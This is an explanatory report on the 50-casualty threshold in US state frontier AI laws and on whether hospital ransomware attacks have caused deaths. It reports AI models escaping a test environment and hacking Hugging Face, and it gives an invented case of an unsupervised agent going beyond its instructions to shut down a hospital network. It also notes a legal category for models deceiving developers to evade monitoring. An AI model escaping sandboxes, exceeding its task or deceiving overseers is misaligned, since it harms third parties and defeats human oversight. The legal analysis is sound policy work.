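# Deaths caused by cyberattacks and casualty thresholds in frontier AI laws

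## Frontier AI laws and the 50-person threshold

California, New York and Illinois have each enacted a law on the most powerful AI models. All three laws require the companies that build these models to manage "catastrophic risk", which they define partly by a number of casualties. Broadly, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will play a material part in a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve a model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack, or a crime such as murder or theft, with no meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user.

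A nerve agent or an engineered virus could clearly kill more than 50 people at once. A cyberattack physically harms people only when something that depends on the attacked computers fails, such as a hospital, a power grid or a pump. Whether one attack could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people in this way is an empirical question. If it could not, the casualty half of the definition would rarely, if ever, apply to cyberattacks.

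### Models, attacks and deaths

The laws define a foundation model as an AI model with broad training data, general-purpose output and a wide range of uses. The models behind familiar chatbots are examples. A frontier model is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. A frontier developer is a company or person that has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model.

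Most of the duties apply to large frontier developers, those that together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. They have to publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. Every frontier developer, large or not, has to report critical safety incidents to the state, within 15 days in California and within 72 hours in New York and Illinois. These incidents include any harm that results when a catastrophic risk materializes.

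A cyberattack is a deliberate, unauthorised attempt to break into computers or networks, or to disrupt, damage or take control of them. Much of the evidence about deaths concerns ransomware, malicious software that locks an organisation's systems or data until the organisation pays. Other attacks target operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps, valves, breakers and turbines. At a water company, for example, the controller that doses the water with chlorine is operational technology, while the computer that prints bills is ordinary office technology. An attacker who reaches the controller can change the water supplied to customers.

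Deaths caused by a cyberattack can be hard to count because some appear only as a raised death rate. Suppose that 30 of every 1,000 patients admitted to a hospital normally die before discharge. Ransomware then locks the hospital's records for a month, during which the hospital admits 1,000 patients and 36 of them die. The six deaths above the expected 30 are excess deaths. Suppose also that investigators trace one of the six to a blood test result that reached the doctors hours late because of the attack. That is an identified death, meaning that an investigation attributes a known person's death at least partly to the attack. If the attack also caused the other five, they are statistical deaths. Nobody could tell from the 36 patients' files which five would otherwise have lived.

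The five extra deaths in this example may be due to chance. A hospital that expects 30 deaths a month will often have five or six more or fewer by chance alone, so researchers need many hospitals or a very large effect to detect statistical deaths. The state definitions set a number of people but don't specify what kind of evidence is enough.

### From "mass casualties" to 100 to 50

California's SB 1047, the first of these bills, used the phrase "mass casualties" without defining it or setting a numerical threshold. Senator Scott Wiener wrote the bill, and the legislature passed it in 2024. It was much stricter than its successors: it would have required developers to build in a way to shut down their models and barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. In his veto message, he accepted the need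 for safety rules but objected to a solution that lacked "an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". He then convened an expert working group, which published its final report in June 2025.

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, aimed to put that report into law, and it did include a casualty threshold. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis *SB 53* (2025), prepared for a hearing on 16 July, gave the threshold as more than 100 people killed or seriously injured. The committee's September analysis, also titled *SB 53* (2025), gave it as more than 50. Newsom signed that version on 29 September 2025, and the enacted text, available as *California SB 53* (2025) in AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents, keeps the threshold of more than 50. The law took effect on 1 January 2026.

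Between July and September, the legislature halved the casualty threshold from 100 to 50 but, for cyberattacks at least, made the rest of the definition a good deal harder to meet. In the July version, the casualties could arise from "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", and it was enough for a model to be able to conduct or assist in a cyberattack. The September version, which was enacted, required a single incident and a cyberattack that the model carried out with no meaningful human oversight. The July wording could have covered a criminal gang that used a model to help it attack twenty hospitals over two months, if the whole campaign caused more than 100 casualties. The enacted wording would be hard to apply to that campaign, even with the lower threshold.

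The definition of catastrophic risk in both committee analyses counts serious injuries as well as deaths, so the threshold is lower than summaries of the law tend to suggest. Both analyses open by describing these risks as those that would cause more than 100, or more than 50, "deaths".

New York also started with a threshold of 100 people. The legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, and the text in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) defined "critical harm" as the death or serious injury of "one hundred or more people". The threshold mattered more then than it does now, because the act barred large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act on 19 December 2025 on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it. In her memorandum,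 quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she criticized broad obligations "without adequate specificity".

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the amendment on 27 March 2026. It replaced the whole article with a new one modelled on California's. The new text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, changes the casualty threshold to "more than fifty people" and removes the ban on deployment.

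The 2025 act was to take effect 90 days after it became law. Digital Policy Alert's *Governor signed Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025) gives that date as 19 March 2026, eight days before Hochul signed the amendment. On paper, then, the 100-person version took effect, but for at most eight days. The amendment moved the effective date to 1 January 2027, and the state's published code now lists that date for the entire article.

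Some commentary still describes New York's repealed text. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), written for the law firm Skadden in July, gives New York a 100-person threshold and says the state covers only models that cost more than $100 million in computing to train. Both details come from the repealed text, and neither is in the current statute, which sets the threshold at more than 50 people. Other firms describe the current law correctly. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, for example, treats the New York and California definitions as the same.

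HB 3506, an earlier bill in the Illinois General Assembly, set the threshold for "critical risk" at more than 100 people. SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, uses a threshold of more than 50. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls its definition "virtually identical" to those of California and New York. Unlike those states, Illinois requires a yearly independent audit of large developers.

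Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in Congress with four colleagues on 23 July 2026. The definition in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is nearly the same as the state definition, including the threshold of more than 50 people, but it adds cyber weapons to the list of weapons that a model might help someone build. The House referred the bill to two committees on the day it was introduced. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), a bill-tracking page, showed no further action as of 9 September 2026. The bill will lapse unless both chambers pass it before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

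Michigan's HB 4668 still uses the older threshold of 100 people. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of these bills up to June 2026 by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the bill as "not close to final approval".

| Law or bill | People killed or seriously injured | Status | Effective date |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | "Mass casualties", no number | Vetoed, September 2024 | None |
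| California SB 53 | More than 50 (more than 100 in July 2025) | Signed 29 September 2025 | 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act, 2025 text | 100 or more | Signed 19 December 2025, since repealed | 19 March 2026, on paper |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | More than 50 | Signed 27 March 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | More than 50 | Signed 6 July 2026 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |
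| Federal FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | More than 50 | In committee as of 9 September 2026 | None |
| Michigan HB 4668 | 100 | Pending as of June 2026 | None |

### Why 50?

Neither the legislative findings in SB 53 nor the committee's September analysis explains why the casualty figure fell from 100 to 50. The bill's sixteen opening findings mention AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control, but no casualty figure. The analysis lists thirteen changes made since the committee passed the bill, including a higher revenue cut-off, lower penalties and the loss of mandatory audits, and presents them all as narrowing the bill to meet its opponents' concerns. The lower casualty figure is not on the list. The nearest entry is a general line about "narrowing and refining various definitions", but a lower casualty figure, taken alone, widens the definition. Perhaps the lower number was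 a concession to the bill's supporters in exchange for the tighter wording around it. That would explain both changes, but it is a guess.

New York and Illinois do not help explain the choice of 50. The recorded purpose of the New York amendment was to bring the state into line with California, as Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains, and that is a reason to copy California's number whatever it is. Illinois and the FRONTIER Act's sponsors adopted the same definition almost word for word. The shared figure therefore looks much more like one unexplained decision, made in Sacramento between July and September 2025 and copied three times, than four separate judgements that catastrophe begins at 50 casualties.

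No one in California is required to review the 50-person threshold. SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to review only the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" each year, with the first review due by 1 January 2027. Under the FRONTIER Act, an under secretary of commerce could raise the computing and financial thresholds by regulation, but not the casualty figure. By contrast, New York's new AI office can recommend changes to any part of the state's law in its annual reports, which begin in January 2028, and the Illinois agency can do the same from 2029.

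## How the casualty clause works, term by term

The three states each define catastrophic risk in one long sentence, with almost the same wording. The definition covers a developer's training, storage, use or release of a frontier model.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the New York State Senate's amended text and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* each define "property" and "model weight", but none defines "serious injury", "single incident", "materially contribute", "cyberattack" or "loss of control". Plausible readings of the undefined terms differ enough to change which attacks count.

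### The risk and the developer's part in it

"Foreseeable" could mean what the developer actually anticipated or what a careful developer would have anticipated. The first reading would reward a company for not looking for risks, and courts usually use the second.

California's attorney general has made a foreseeability argument about an AI-run hack. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The attorney general sued OpenAI in November. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the complaint, which calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The argument depends on what OpenAI knew about its models in general, not on whether anyone there predicted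 a break-in at Hugging Face.

A developer whose own tests show that a model can break into hospital networks would struggle to call such an attack unforeseeable. But the definition also requires the casualties to be foreseeable, so the developer could accept that a break-in was likely but deny that it could hurt 51 people.

"Material" presumably excludes far-fetched risks, but the acts set no minimum probability. A one-in-ten chance of 60 deaths is material under any interpretation, but a one-in-100,000 chance of 1,000 deaths is material only if a large enough toll can make up for a very small probability.

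A model can "materially contribute" to a death without being its sole cause, since the criminal who aimed it at a hospital and the hospital that kept no backups can also have contributed. It is unclear how much the model must add. For example, a model might find a flaw that a free scanning tool would have found an hour later. The model contributed if any more-than-trivial contribution is enough, but perhaps not if the test requires that the harm would not have happened without it. The only guidance in the acts is circular, because it excludes harm from a model combined with other software if the model "did not materially contribute to the harm".

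This dispute probably matters less for cyberattacks than for weapons. The definition already requires the model to carry out the attack with no meaningful human oversight, so its part in the break-in will usually be large. (It is also unclear how much oversight is "meaningful". A person who approves each step is clearly overseeing the model, but someone who starts it on Friday and reads the log on Monday probably isn't.) The link between the attack and a patient's death is harder to establish. If an attack forces an ambulance to drive 20 minutes further with a man who might have died anyway, doctors may disagree about whether it contributed to his death at all.

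### Fifty-one people, or a billion dollars

Deaths and serious injuries are counted together. Fifty-one deaths meet the threshold, as do three deaths and 48 serious injuries. A lawyer could argue for two separate tests, more than 50 deaths or more than 50 serious injuries, but then a seriously injured person who died would oddly drop out of the injury count.

The acts use three different phrases for injury. The definition of catastrophic risk uses "serious injury", the list of reportable incidents uses "bodily injury", and the rule on urgent warnings uses "serious physical injury". Because the definition of catastrophic risk omits "bodily" and "physical", someone could argue that severe psychiatric harm counts towards the threshold of 50, but a court could just as easily attribute the difference to loose drafting.

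Other statutes show how much the choice of definition matters. California's workplace safety law treats an injury as serious if it requires inpatient hospital care beyond observation or testing, or if the worker loses a limb or an eye. New York's insurance law on car accidents, which uses the exact phrase "serious injury", counts any fracture and lasting limits on the use of a body part. If a cyberattack delays a patient's stroke treatment by two hours and the patient is left with a permanently weak arm, New York's test would probably count the injury. California's test fits badly because the patient would have been in hospital anyway.

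A hospital attack that delays treatment makes existing illnesses worse rather than inflicting new wounds, and the text does not settle whether "injury" includes that worsening. If it does, the count could grow quickly, because many more patients suffer lasting harm from late treatment than die of it. Otherwise, a hospital attack would have to reach the threshold almost entirely through deaths. The broader reading seems better, since there is little reason to count a patient who died after going untreated but exclude one who survived with brain damage.

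Property damage alone can meet the definition, so developers have to consider cyberattacks even if no attack could ever injure 51 people. For example, an unsupervised agent (a model that takes actions on a computer by itself) could meet it by stealing $1.2 billion in cryptocurrency without hurting anyone. "Property" includes intangible property, so destroyed data plausibly counts too. All three acts exclude a fall in the value of equity, so a hospital chain's market value could drop by $3 billion after an attack without adding to the total. Lost revenue and the cost of rebuilding computer systems are harder to classify.

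### One incident or many

Suppose an attacking model inserts malicious code into a software update, 200 hospitals install it on the same night, and one patient dies at each of 60 of them. This is one incident with 60 deaths if incidents are counted by the attacker's act, but 60 incidents with one death each, none close to the threshold, if they are counted by hospital. A single incident is the more natural reading because the definition ties the incident to what the model does, and here the model did one thing.

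It is harder to say whether a week-long campaign counts as one incident. If a thousand copies of a model break into a thousand hospitals separately, all following one instruction, the shared instruction is a reason to count one incident. But California removed "scheme, or course of conduct" from its bill, which suggests that separate break-ins count separately, even when the same attacker is behind them.

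The harm has to arise from a single incident, but the acts don't require it to happen on the same day as the incident. A patient who dies three weeks after a shutdown can count if the shutdown contributed to the death.

### Assessing the risk before anyone is hurt

One of the casualty threshold's two functions is to determine which risks a developer must address in advance, even if no one has died.

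A large frontier developer must publish a framework describing how it decides whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, how it reduces that risk, and how it reviews those measures before releasing the model or using it extensively internally. When it releases a new model, it must also publish summaries of its assessments and their results. In California, it also sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary every three months of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, such as the risk of a model getting around the systems meant to oversee it.

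According to the September analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the bill sets no particular standards for these documents and "simply requires developers to explain whether and how they assess" catastrophic risks. A company could write that it sees no realistic way for its model to hurt more than 50 people through a cyberattack and then describe only the financial risk. Whether that conclusion is fair depends on whether one attack can cause 51 casualties. A company that didn't believe its own statement would break the rule against materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. That rule applies to every frontier developer and exempts reasonable statements made in good faith.

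The threshold also affects which employee reports are protected. California protects staff responsible for assessing these risks if they report that the company's activities pose "a specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk. The protection applies even if no accident has happened, as long as they have reasonable cause to believe the danger exists.

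The exact casualty threshold probably matters little for these advance duties. Nobody can forecast the toll of an unprecedented attack precisely enough to tell 40 casualties from 60, so a threshold of 100 would have led to much the same assessments. The threshold matters more after an incident, when people can count the casualties.

### Reporting an incident afterwards

The threshold also helps determine which events a developer must report. All three states list the same four kinds of critical safety incident, but only two of the four depend on the definition of catastrophic risk.

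| What happens | Harm required | Role of the 50-person threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Someone accesses, alters or copies a frontier model's weights without authorisation | One death or bodily injury | None |
| A catastrophic risk materializes | Some harm, but how much is open to dispute | Direct, on the stricter reading |
| A developer or user loses control of a frontier model | One death or bodily injury | None |
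| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this | None | Indirect: the deception must show "materially increased catastrophic risk" |

Model weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how a model responds. Someone who copies them can run the model without its developer's safeguards, but theft of the weights is reportable only once it leads to a death or injury. The committee's September analysis lists this kind of limit among the changes that narrowed the bill. Legislators had limited "certain categories" of incident to those that result in harm.

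The injury does not have to be serious. If someone loses control of a frontier model and one person breaks a wrist as a result, the developer has to report it.

California's act has a second, wider list in its whistleblower provisions. This list covers all foundation models and includes thefts of model weights that damage property. But it only helps to identify which employees are protected, and doesn't add to what a company must report.

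*California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state said the Hugging Face hack, an early test of the reporting rules, did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. This fits the law's text, under which a break-in that injures nobody can't qualify as loss of control, however clearly the models had escaped. The deception category requires a model to deceive its developer, which breaking out of a test environment doesn't necessarily involve. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI, which had opposed the law, made that request.

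*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes SB 53's main purpose as producing evidence about AI risks to guide later policy. It also says California will need to ensure that the government receives enough information on serious incidents. The Hugging Face hack shows why. Models broke out of a test and attacked another company, and the reporting rules did not require anyone to tell the state.

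The deadline for reporting a qualifying incident is 15 days in California and 72 hours in Illinois and New York, but when it starts may matter more than how long it is. California's deadline runs from "discovering" the incident. Illinois's runs from when the developer learns enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. New York's runs from either that point or when the developer determines that an incident has occurred.

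Suppose a model shuts down a hospital in March, doctors tell reporters that week that a patient died because of it, and an official review confirms this in September. In Illinois, the developer would probably have to report in March. In California, it could argue that it discovered the incident only in September, which would make the gap between the two states' reporting deadlines six months rather than 12 days.

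A reasonable belief might not require an identified death. If the hospital's death rate rose far beyond what chance could explain, a developer would have good reason to believe that the shutdown had killed at least one patient. A category that requires only one death is much easier to satisfy with statistical evidence than a threshold of more than 50.

All three states also require the developer to warn a suitable authority, such as the police or a public safety agency, within 24 hours if an incident "poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury". Read literally, this rule covers only events that already count as critical safety incidents. Suppose a developer learns that its model has escaped control and disabled an intensive care unit, but no patient has yet been harmed. The loss-of-control category would not yet apply, so the warning would become compulsory only after the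 first injury, unless the model had also deceived the developer. Legislators are very unlikely to have intended this, and a regulator would probably read the rule more broadly, though any sensible company would give the warning anyway.

Every frontier developer has to report, but only large ones face penalties for failing to do so. California's maximum is $1 million per violation. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* gives the Illinois limits as $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and New York's are the same.

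### Three deaths in a hospital network

An invented case shows how these categories fit together. A security company tells an agent built on a frontier model to look for weaknesses in a client's network and leaves it running unsupervised over a weekend. The agent finds a password that also opens the network of a hospital group, which never agreed to any test, and shuts that network down. Three patients die. Investigators attribute all three deaths to the shutdown and find no other serious injuries.

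The agent broke into a network and disabled it with no one supervising it, which fits the cyberattack part of the definition. The next question is whether the harm resulted from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk".

The case for "no" is that a risk materializes when the feared harm occurs, which here means more than 50 casualties or more than $1 billion in property damage. Three deaths meet neither threshold. The rest of the list supports this reading, because legislators wrote "death or bodily injury" where they wanted a single death to be enough, and they did not use that phrase here. If any harm from an unsupervised cyberattack counted, the limits on the other categories would also have much less effect.

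The argument for "yes" is that the acts define catastrophic risk as a risk, not an outcome. Suppose the developer's framework had identified a real chance that an unsupervised agent would disable a hospital group and kill 60 people. An agent has now disabled a hospital group, and three people have died. One could say that the risk came true and that luck limited the deaths. The category requires "harm" but doesn't specify how much. California's act also requires courts to construe it liberally to carry out its stated purposes, which include warning the authorities about emerging risks, and reporting an attack that could have killed 60 people would serve that purpose.

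The stricter reading is probably right. It is awkward to say that a risk of more than 50 casualties has materialized when there were three, and an instruction to read an act liberally does not usually let a court ignore a number. The broader reading would also be hard to apply, because someone would have to estimate after each small incident how many people it could have hurt. But if the shutdown also destroyed more than $1 billion worth of data and equipment, a catastrophic risk would have materialized on either reading, and the developer would have to report it even if no patient had died.

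The remaining possibility is loss of control, for which three deaths are more than enough. On a broad reading of the phrase, this was a loss of control, because the agent attacked a hospital that neither its developer nor its user wanted to attack, and nobody was in a position to stop it. The California attorney general seems to use the phrase in roughly this way. Johnson reports that, in the complaint against OpenAI, the attorney general warns that almost anything connected to a computer could be at risk "in a future loss-of-control event".

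On a narrow reading, the security company never lost control of the agent, because it never tried to exercise that control. Someone could have logged in on Saturday and switched the agent off. The definition of catastrophic risk supports this reading, because it lists conduct without human oversight separately from "evading the control" of the developer or user. California's legislative findings also name AI-enabled hacking and loss of control as different dangers. If leaving a model alone were the same as losing control of it, listing them separately would add little.

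The broad reading seems somewhat stronger. "Loss of control" is a wider phrase than "evading control", and people often lose control of things through neglect. A driver who falls asleep has lost control of the car, even though the brakes still work. The agent also did more than run unwatched, because it went beyond its instructions. The developer would be wise to report the incident.

If a criminal had told the same agent to shut down the same hospital group and then left it to work, the answer would probably change. The agent would be doing what its user wanted, so it would be hard to say the user had lost control. The developer might have lost control if the criminal had tricked the model into ignoring its safeguards, but calling every misuse a loss of control reads the phrase very broadly. On the most likely readings, a developer would have to report three accidental deaths but not three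 deaths from a deliberate attack, unless the criminal had stolen the model's weights or the model had deceived its developer.

### New York's provision on who else is responsible

Section 1427(3) of New York's act also bears on causation. It provides that nothing in the act prevents a large frontier developer from asserting that another "person, entity, or factor" may be responsible for harm from a catastrophic risk or critical safety incident. In the invented case, the developer could blame the security company for leaving the agent unattended, or the hospital group for allowing access to its network with a shared password. "Factor" is broad enough to include the patients' own illnesses.

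The provision preserves this argument but does not ensure that it succeeds. The test of material contribution stays the same, because the hospital's carelessness and the developer's model can both have contributed to a death. In a penalty case over a missing report, a developer might still cite the provision to argue that the hospital's failures killed the patients and that there was therefore no incident to report. That argument looks weak, because the provision concerns harm "resulting from" a catastrophic risk or critical safety incident, so it applies only if there was one. A developer could deny that loss of control caused the deaths without relying on the provision, since the loss-of-control category already requires causation.

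Section 1427(3) is probably most useful to developers in lawsuits brought under other laws. New York's act gives victims no right to sue under it, so the patients' families would have to rely on ordinary law, such as negligence. A developer that reports an incident must explain why it qualifies, and in a negligence case that explanation could look like an admission of fault. The provision helps the developer report that its model was involved in three deaths while still maintaining that someone else was to blame.

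California's act has no such provision, and neither did the engrossed version of the Illinois bill, which preceded final passage. Developers in those states can presumably make the same argument under general law, since neither text forbids it. Section 1427(3) does not mention smaller frontier developers in New York, so they are in the same position.

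## Deaths attributed to individual hospital attacks

Investigators or lawyers have closely examined three deaths that followed ransomware attacks on hospitals or their suppliers. The patients were a 78-year-old woman in Germany in 2020, a baby born in Alabama in 2019, and a patient in London in 2024 whose identity the hospital has kept private. The London case is the only one in which an official investigation concluded that the attack contributed to the death. However, the German prosecutors, the Alabama lawyers and the London reviewers applied different tests of causation, which can lead to different conclusions.

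### Düsseldorf, 2020

Düsseldorf University Hospital found ransomware on its network on 10 September 2020. The attackers had used a flaw in remote-access software. The hospital said it had installed the fix as soon as it was released, so the attackers may have got in earlier and waited for months. According to *German hospital ransomware attack (2020)*, an entry in the Cyber Law Toolkit, an online collection of cases for international lawyers, the attack disabled 30 servers, including systems for coordinating staff, beds and treatment. The hospital cancelled hundreds of operations and other procedures and stopped admitting new patients.

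The attackers probably hit the hospital by mistake. They addressed their ransom note to Heinrich Heine University, with which the hospital is affiliated, and handed over the decryption key without payment when police told them they had shut down a hospital. Restoring the data still took nearly two weeks, during which the hospital could work at no more than half its usual capacity.

On the night of 11 September, the hospital could not accept a woman with an aortic aneurysm, a dangerous bulge in the body's main artery. An ambulance took her 32 kilometres to Wuppertal instead. Landtag Nordrhein-Westfalen's *Auf neuem Höchststand* (2020), a written exchange between state legislators and the state government, puts the delay in her treatment at about an hour. She died shortly after arriving.

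Prosecutors opened a negligent homicide inquiry into the unknown hackers. The state justice ministry suggested at the time that the delay had led to her death, DW reported in *Police probe lethal cyberattack on hospital* (2020). The inquiry later widened to include possible fault by the hospital, according to Teichmann's *Cyberangriffe auf Kliniken* (2025), an article on the law and ethics of hospital attacks.

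After two months, Markus Hartmann, the chief public prosecutor in Cologne, decided that the hackers had not caused the woman's death. He told Wired UK that the delay "was of no relevance to the final outcome", according to Pressman's *Fact check* (2020), a column for Fortune. Hartmann called the woman's illness the sole cause of her death.

Teichmann instead writes that the prosecutors closed the case because they could not prove the causal link with the certainty that criminal law requires. His account leaves open the possibility that the delay killed the woman, whereas Hartmann's statement rules it out. Hartmann's statement should carry more weight because his office ran the investigation, and on that basis the cyberattack did not cause her death.

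The original story continued to circulate after it was corrected. The New York Times had called the woman's death the first known death from a cyberattack, and Pressman notes that Microsoft cited the case in a blog post that November, after Hartmann's conclusion was public. SecureWorld (2024), a cybersecurity news site, still listed her as a patient who died during an ambulance diversion caused by ransomware in an article on whether ransomware kills patients. That is accurate, but a reader would naturally assume that the diversion killed her.

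### Springhill Medical Center, 2019

Ransomware locked the computers of Springhill Medical Center in Mobile, Alabama, on 9 July 2019. That day, the hospital told reporters that a "network event" had not affected patient care. A week later, Teiranni Kidd arrived to have her labour induced because of high blood pressure. She later sued the hospital, her doctor and the doctor's practice. In her *First Amended Complaint*, filed in June 2020, she alleges that nobody told her about the attack.

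Kidd's account of the labour depends on the fetal monitor, which records a baby's heart rate. Staff can normally follow the readings from the nurses' station as well as at the bedside. Kidd alleges that the attack cut off the remote display and left only a paper record beside her bed, so that fewer people than usual were watching the readings.

The readings were normal for about 22 hours. At about 9:30 the next morning, the baby's heart rate began to dip repeatedly, and by 10:29 it was abnormally fast and varied very little. The paper record has significant gaps from 10:31 onwards. A nurse wrote at 10:34 that the monitor's straps had popped off. Nobody attached a monitor directly to the baby's scalp or ordered a caesarean section. The baby, Nicko Silar, was born at about 11:25 with severe brain damage and the umbilical cord around her neck. She died on 16 April 2020, aged nine months.

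The best evidence that the attack mattered came from the doctor, Katelyn Parnell. According to SecureWorld, Parnell told the nurse manager in text messages filed with the court that she would have performed a caesarean if she had seen the monitor's readings, and wrote, "This was preventable." Parnell was a defendant, so she had an obvious interest in blaming the missing readings. The hospital said any blame lay with Parnell, who knew about the cyberattack, and Parnell denied harming the baby, according to the Associated Press's *Suit blames baby's death on cyberattack at Alabama hospital*.

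Kidd did not have to prove that the ransomware itself killed her daughter. She claimed, among other things, that the hospital hid the attack from her, that she would have gone to a safer hospital if she had known, and that staff gave reckless care, for example by not using the scalp monitor. A jury could have accepted either the concealment claim or the reckless care claim without deciding how much difference the missing screens made. It could also have blamed the staff for losing the heart-rate signal, which would have been a problem even without the attack.

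The case did not reach a jury. *Hospital Allegedly Skirting Ransomware Death Suit Settlement* (McGee, 2024) reports that, according to Kidd's lawyers, the two sides settled on 15 April 2024, two weeks before the trial date. A month later, the lawyers asked the court to enforce the agreement, alleging that the hospital was refusing to pay until Kidd accepted new terms. The amount and other terms were withheld from the court papers. A Bloomberg report on the London case (Claims Journal, 2025) also says the hospital settled.

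A settlement is weak evidence of what caused a death. A hospital may settle because it expects to lose, or because a trial over a baby's death would cost more than the settlement even if the hospital won. Parnell's messages make the case for causation much stronger than in Düsseldorf, but no court or independent investigator has ruled on the cause.

### Synnovis, 2024

In the London attack, on 3 June 2024, ransomware disabled the systems of Synnovis, a company that tests blood and other samples for hospitals and family doctors in south-east London. A criminal gang called Qilin said it had demanded $50 million.

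The Synnovis attack disrupted routine care because much of it depends on blood tests. Family doctors across six boroughs could not order blood tests, and hospitals postponed or diverted some operations that involved transfusions. By late September, the two worst-affected hospital groups, King's College Hospital and Guy's and St Thomas', had postponed 10,152 outpatient appointments and 1,710 procedures, according to NHS England's *Update on cyber incident* (2024). Synnovis did not fully restore its services until December.

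In June 2025, King's confirmed that a patient had died unexpectedly during the attack. Its investigators found several contributing factors, including "a long wait for a blood test result" caused by the attack, according to Digital Health News' *Patient death linked to cyber attack on NHS pathology provider* (2025). King's shared the findings with the family but, citing confidentiality, did not disclose the patient's age or the date of death. Its statement also did not name the other factors or explain how much the delay mattered. Claims Journal describes this as the first known case in which health officials publicly confirmed that a cyberattack had caused or contributed to a death.

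The health service also reviewed less serious harm. HSJ (2025), a trade journal for health managers, reported that the review covered three hospital groups, two mental health trusts and family doctors in six boroughs. Three sets of figures became public:

| Figures published | Incidents assessed or confirmed | Low harm | Moderate harm | Severe harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | 498 | 114 | 5 | 0 |
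| January 2025 | Not given | More than 120 | 11 | 2 |
| June 2025 | Nearly 600 | 155 | 14 | 1 |

Digital Health News' *Synnovis attack led to at least five cases of ‘moderate’ patient harm* (2024) reported the November figures, which came from the local health board. They were incomplete because another 91 incidents were still under review, 67 of them at King's, and the board collected data on harm only every three months. Bloomberg obtained the January figures, which appear in Digital Health News' *Synnovis cyber attack caused two cases of severe patient harm* (2025). The June figures come from HSJ's *Nearly 200 patients harmed in major cyber attack* (2025).

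Most of the increase probably reflects reviews that finished late. The fall in severe cases from two to one is harder to explain. Reviewers may have reclassified a case, or the two sets of figures may have covered different organisations.

It is also unclear whether the June figures include the death. HSJ reported on 18 June that the one severe case had prompted an investigation at King's, and King's confirmed the death a week later. The severe case could be the patient who died. If not, the figures omit the death, because the three categories of harm account for all 170 harmed patients HSJ reported.

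These figures roughly show how far the attack fell short of the 50-person threshold. NHS guidance on severe harm covers permanent harm, a need for life-saving care and a possible reduction in life expectancy, according to The Independent's *170 patients harmed as a result of cyber attack*. Almost any definition of "serious injury" would include most of these harms. Moderate harm means a patient needed follow-up care but not immediate life-saving treatment. It could include up to six months of reduced independence, so some of those cases might count too.

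Taking the highest figure for each category and adding the death separately gives two severe cases, 14 moderate cases and one death. These 17 people are a third of the 51 needed. The total would pass 50 only if it included cases of low harm, such as extra observation or a single visit to a clinic, which would not normally be called serious injuries.

### Criminal, civil and safety standards

To prove negligent homicide in Germany, a prosecutor must show that someone breached a duty of care and that the breach caused the death. Teichmann explains that the death must also result from the very risk that the breach created. If the patient might well have died anyway, the prosecution fails. This is so hard to prove that, as of late 2025, no German court had convicted a hospital manager over a cyber incident.

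In a civil negligence case, such as one over a delayed operation, the family usually has to show only that the patient would more likely than not have survived with proper care. A patient-safety review aims to prevent future deaths, so reviewers can list anything that made the death more likely without deciding whether the patient would otherwise have lived.

Two hospital attacks can cause the same number of deaths but differ in how likely they are to have caused any particular death. Suppose an attack delays treatment for 100 very ill patients, and 80 die instead of the 60 who would have died with prompt treatment. The attack caused 20 deaths, but nobody can tell which 20, so the chance that it caused any one of the 80 deaths is 20 in 80, or 25%. If the same delay affected 100 less ill patients and raised deaths from 10 to 30, it would also cause 20 deaths, but the chance that it caused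 any one of the 30 deaths would be 20 in 30, or 67%.

| | Very ill patients | Less ill patients |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths with prompt treatment | 60 of 100 | 10 of 100 |
| Deaths after the delay | 80 of 100 | 30 of 100 |
| Deaths the delay caused | 20 | 20 |
| Chance that the delay caused a given death | 25% | 67% |
| Deaths a criminal court would attribute to it | 0 | 0 |
| Deaths a civil court would attribute to it | 0 | 30 |
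| Deaths a safety review might link to it | Up to 80 | Up to 30 |

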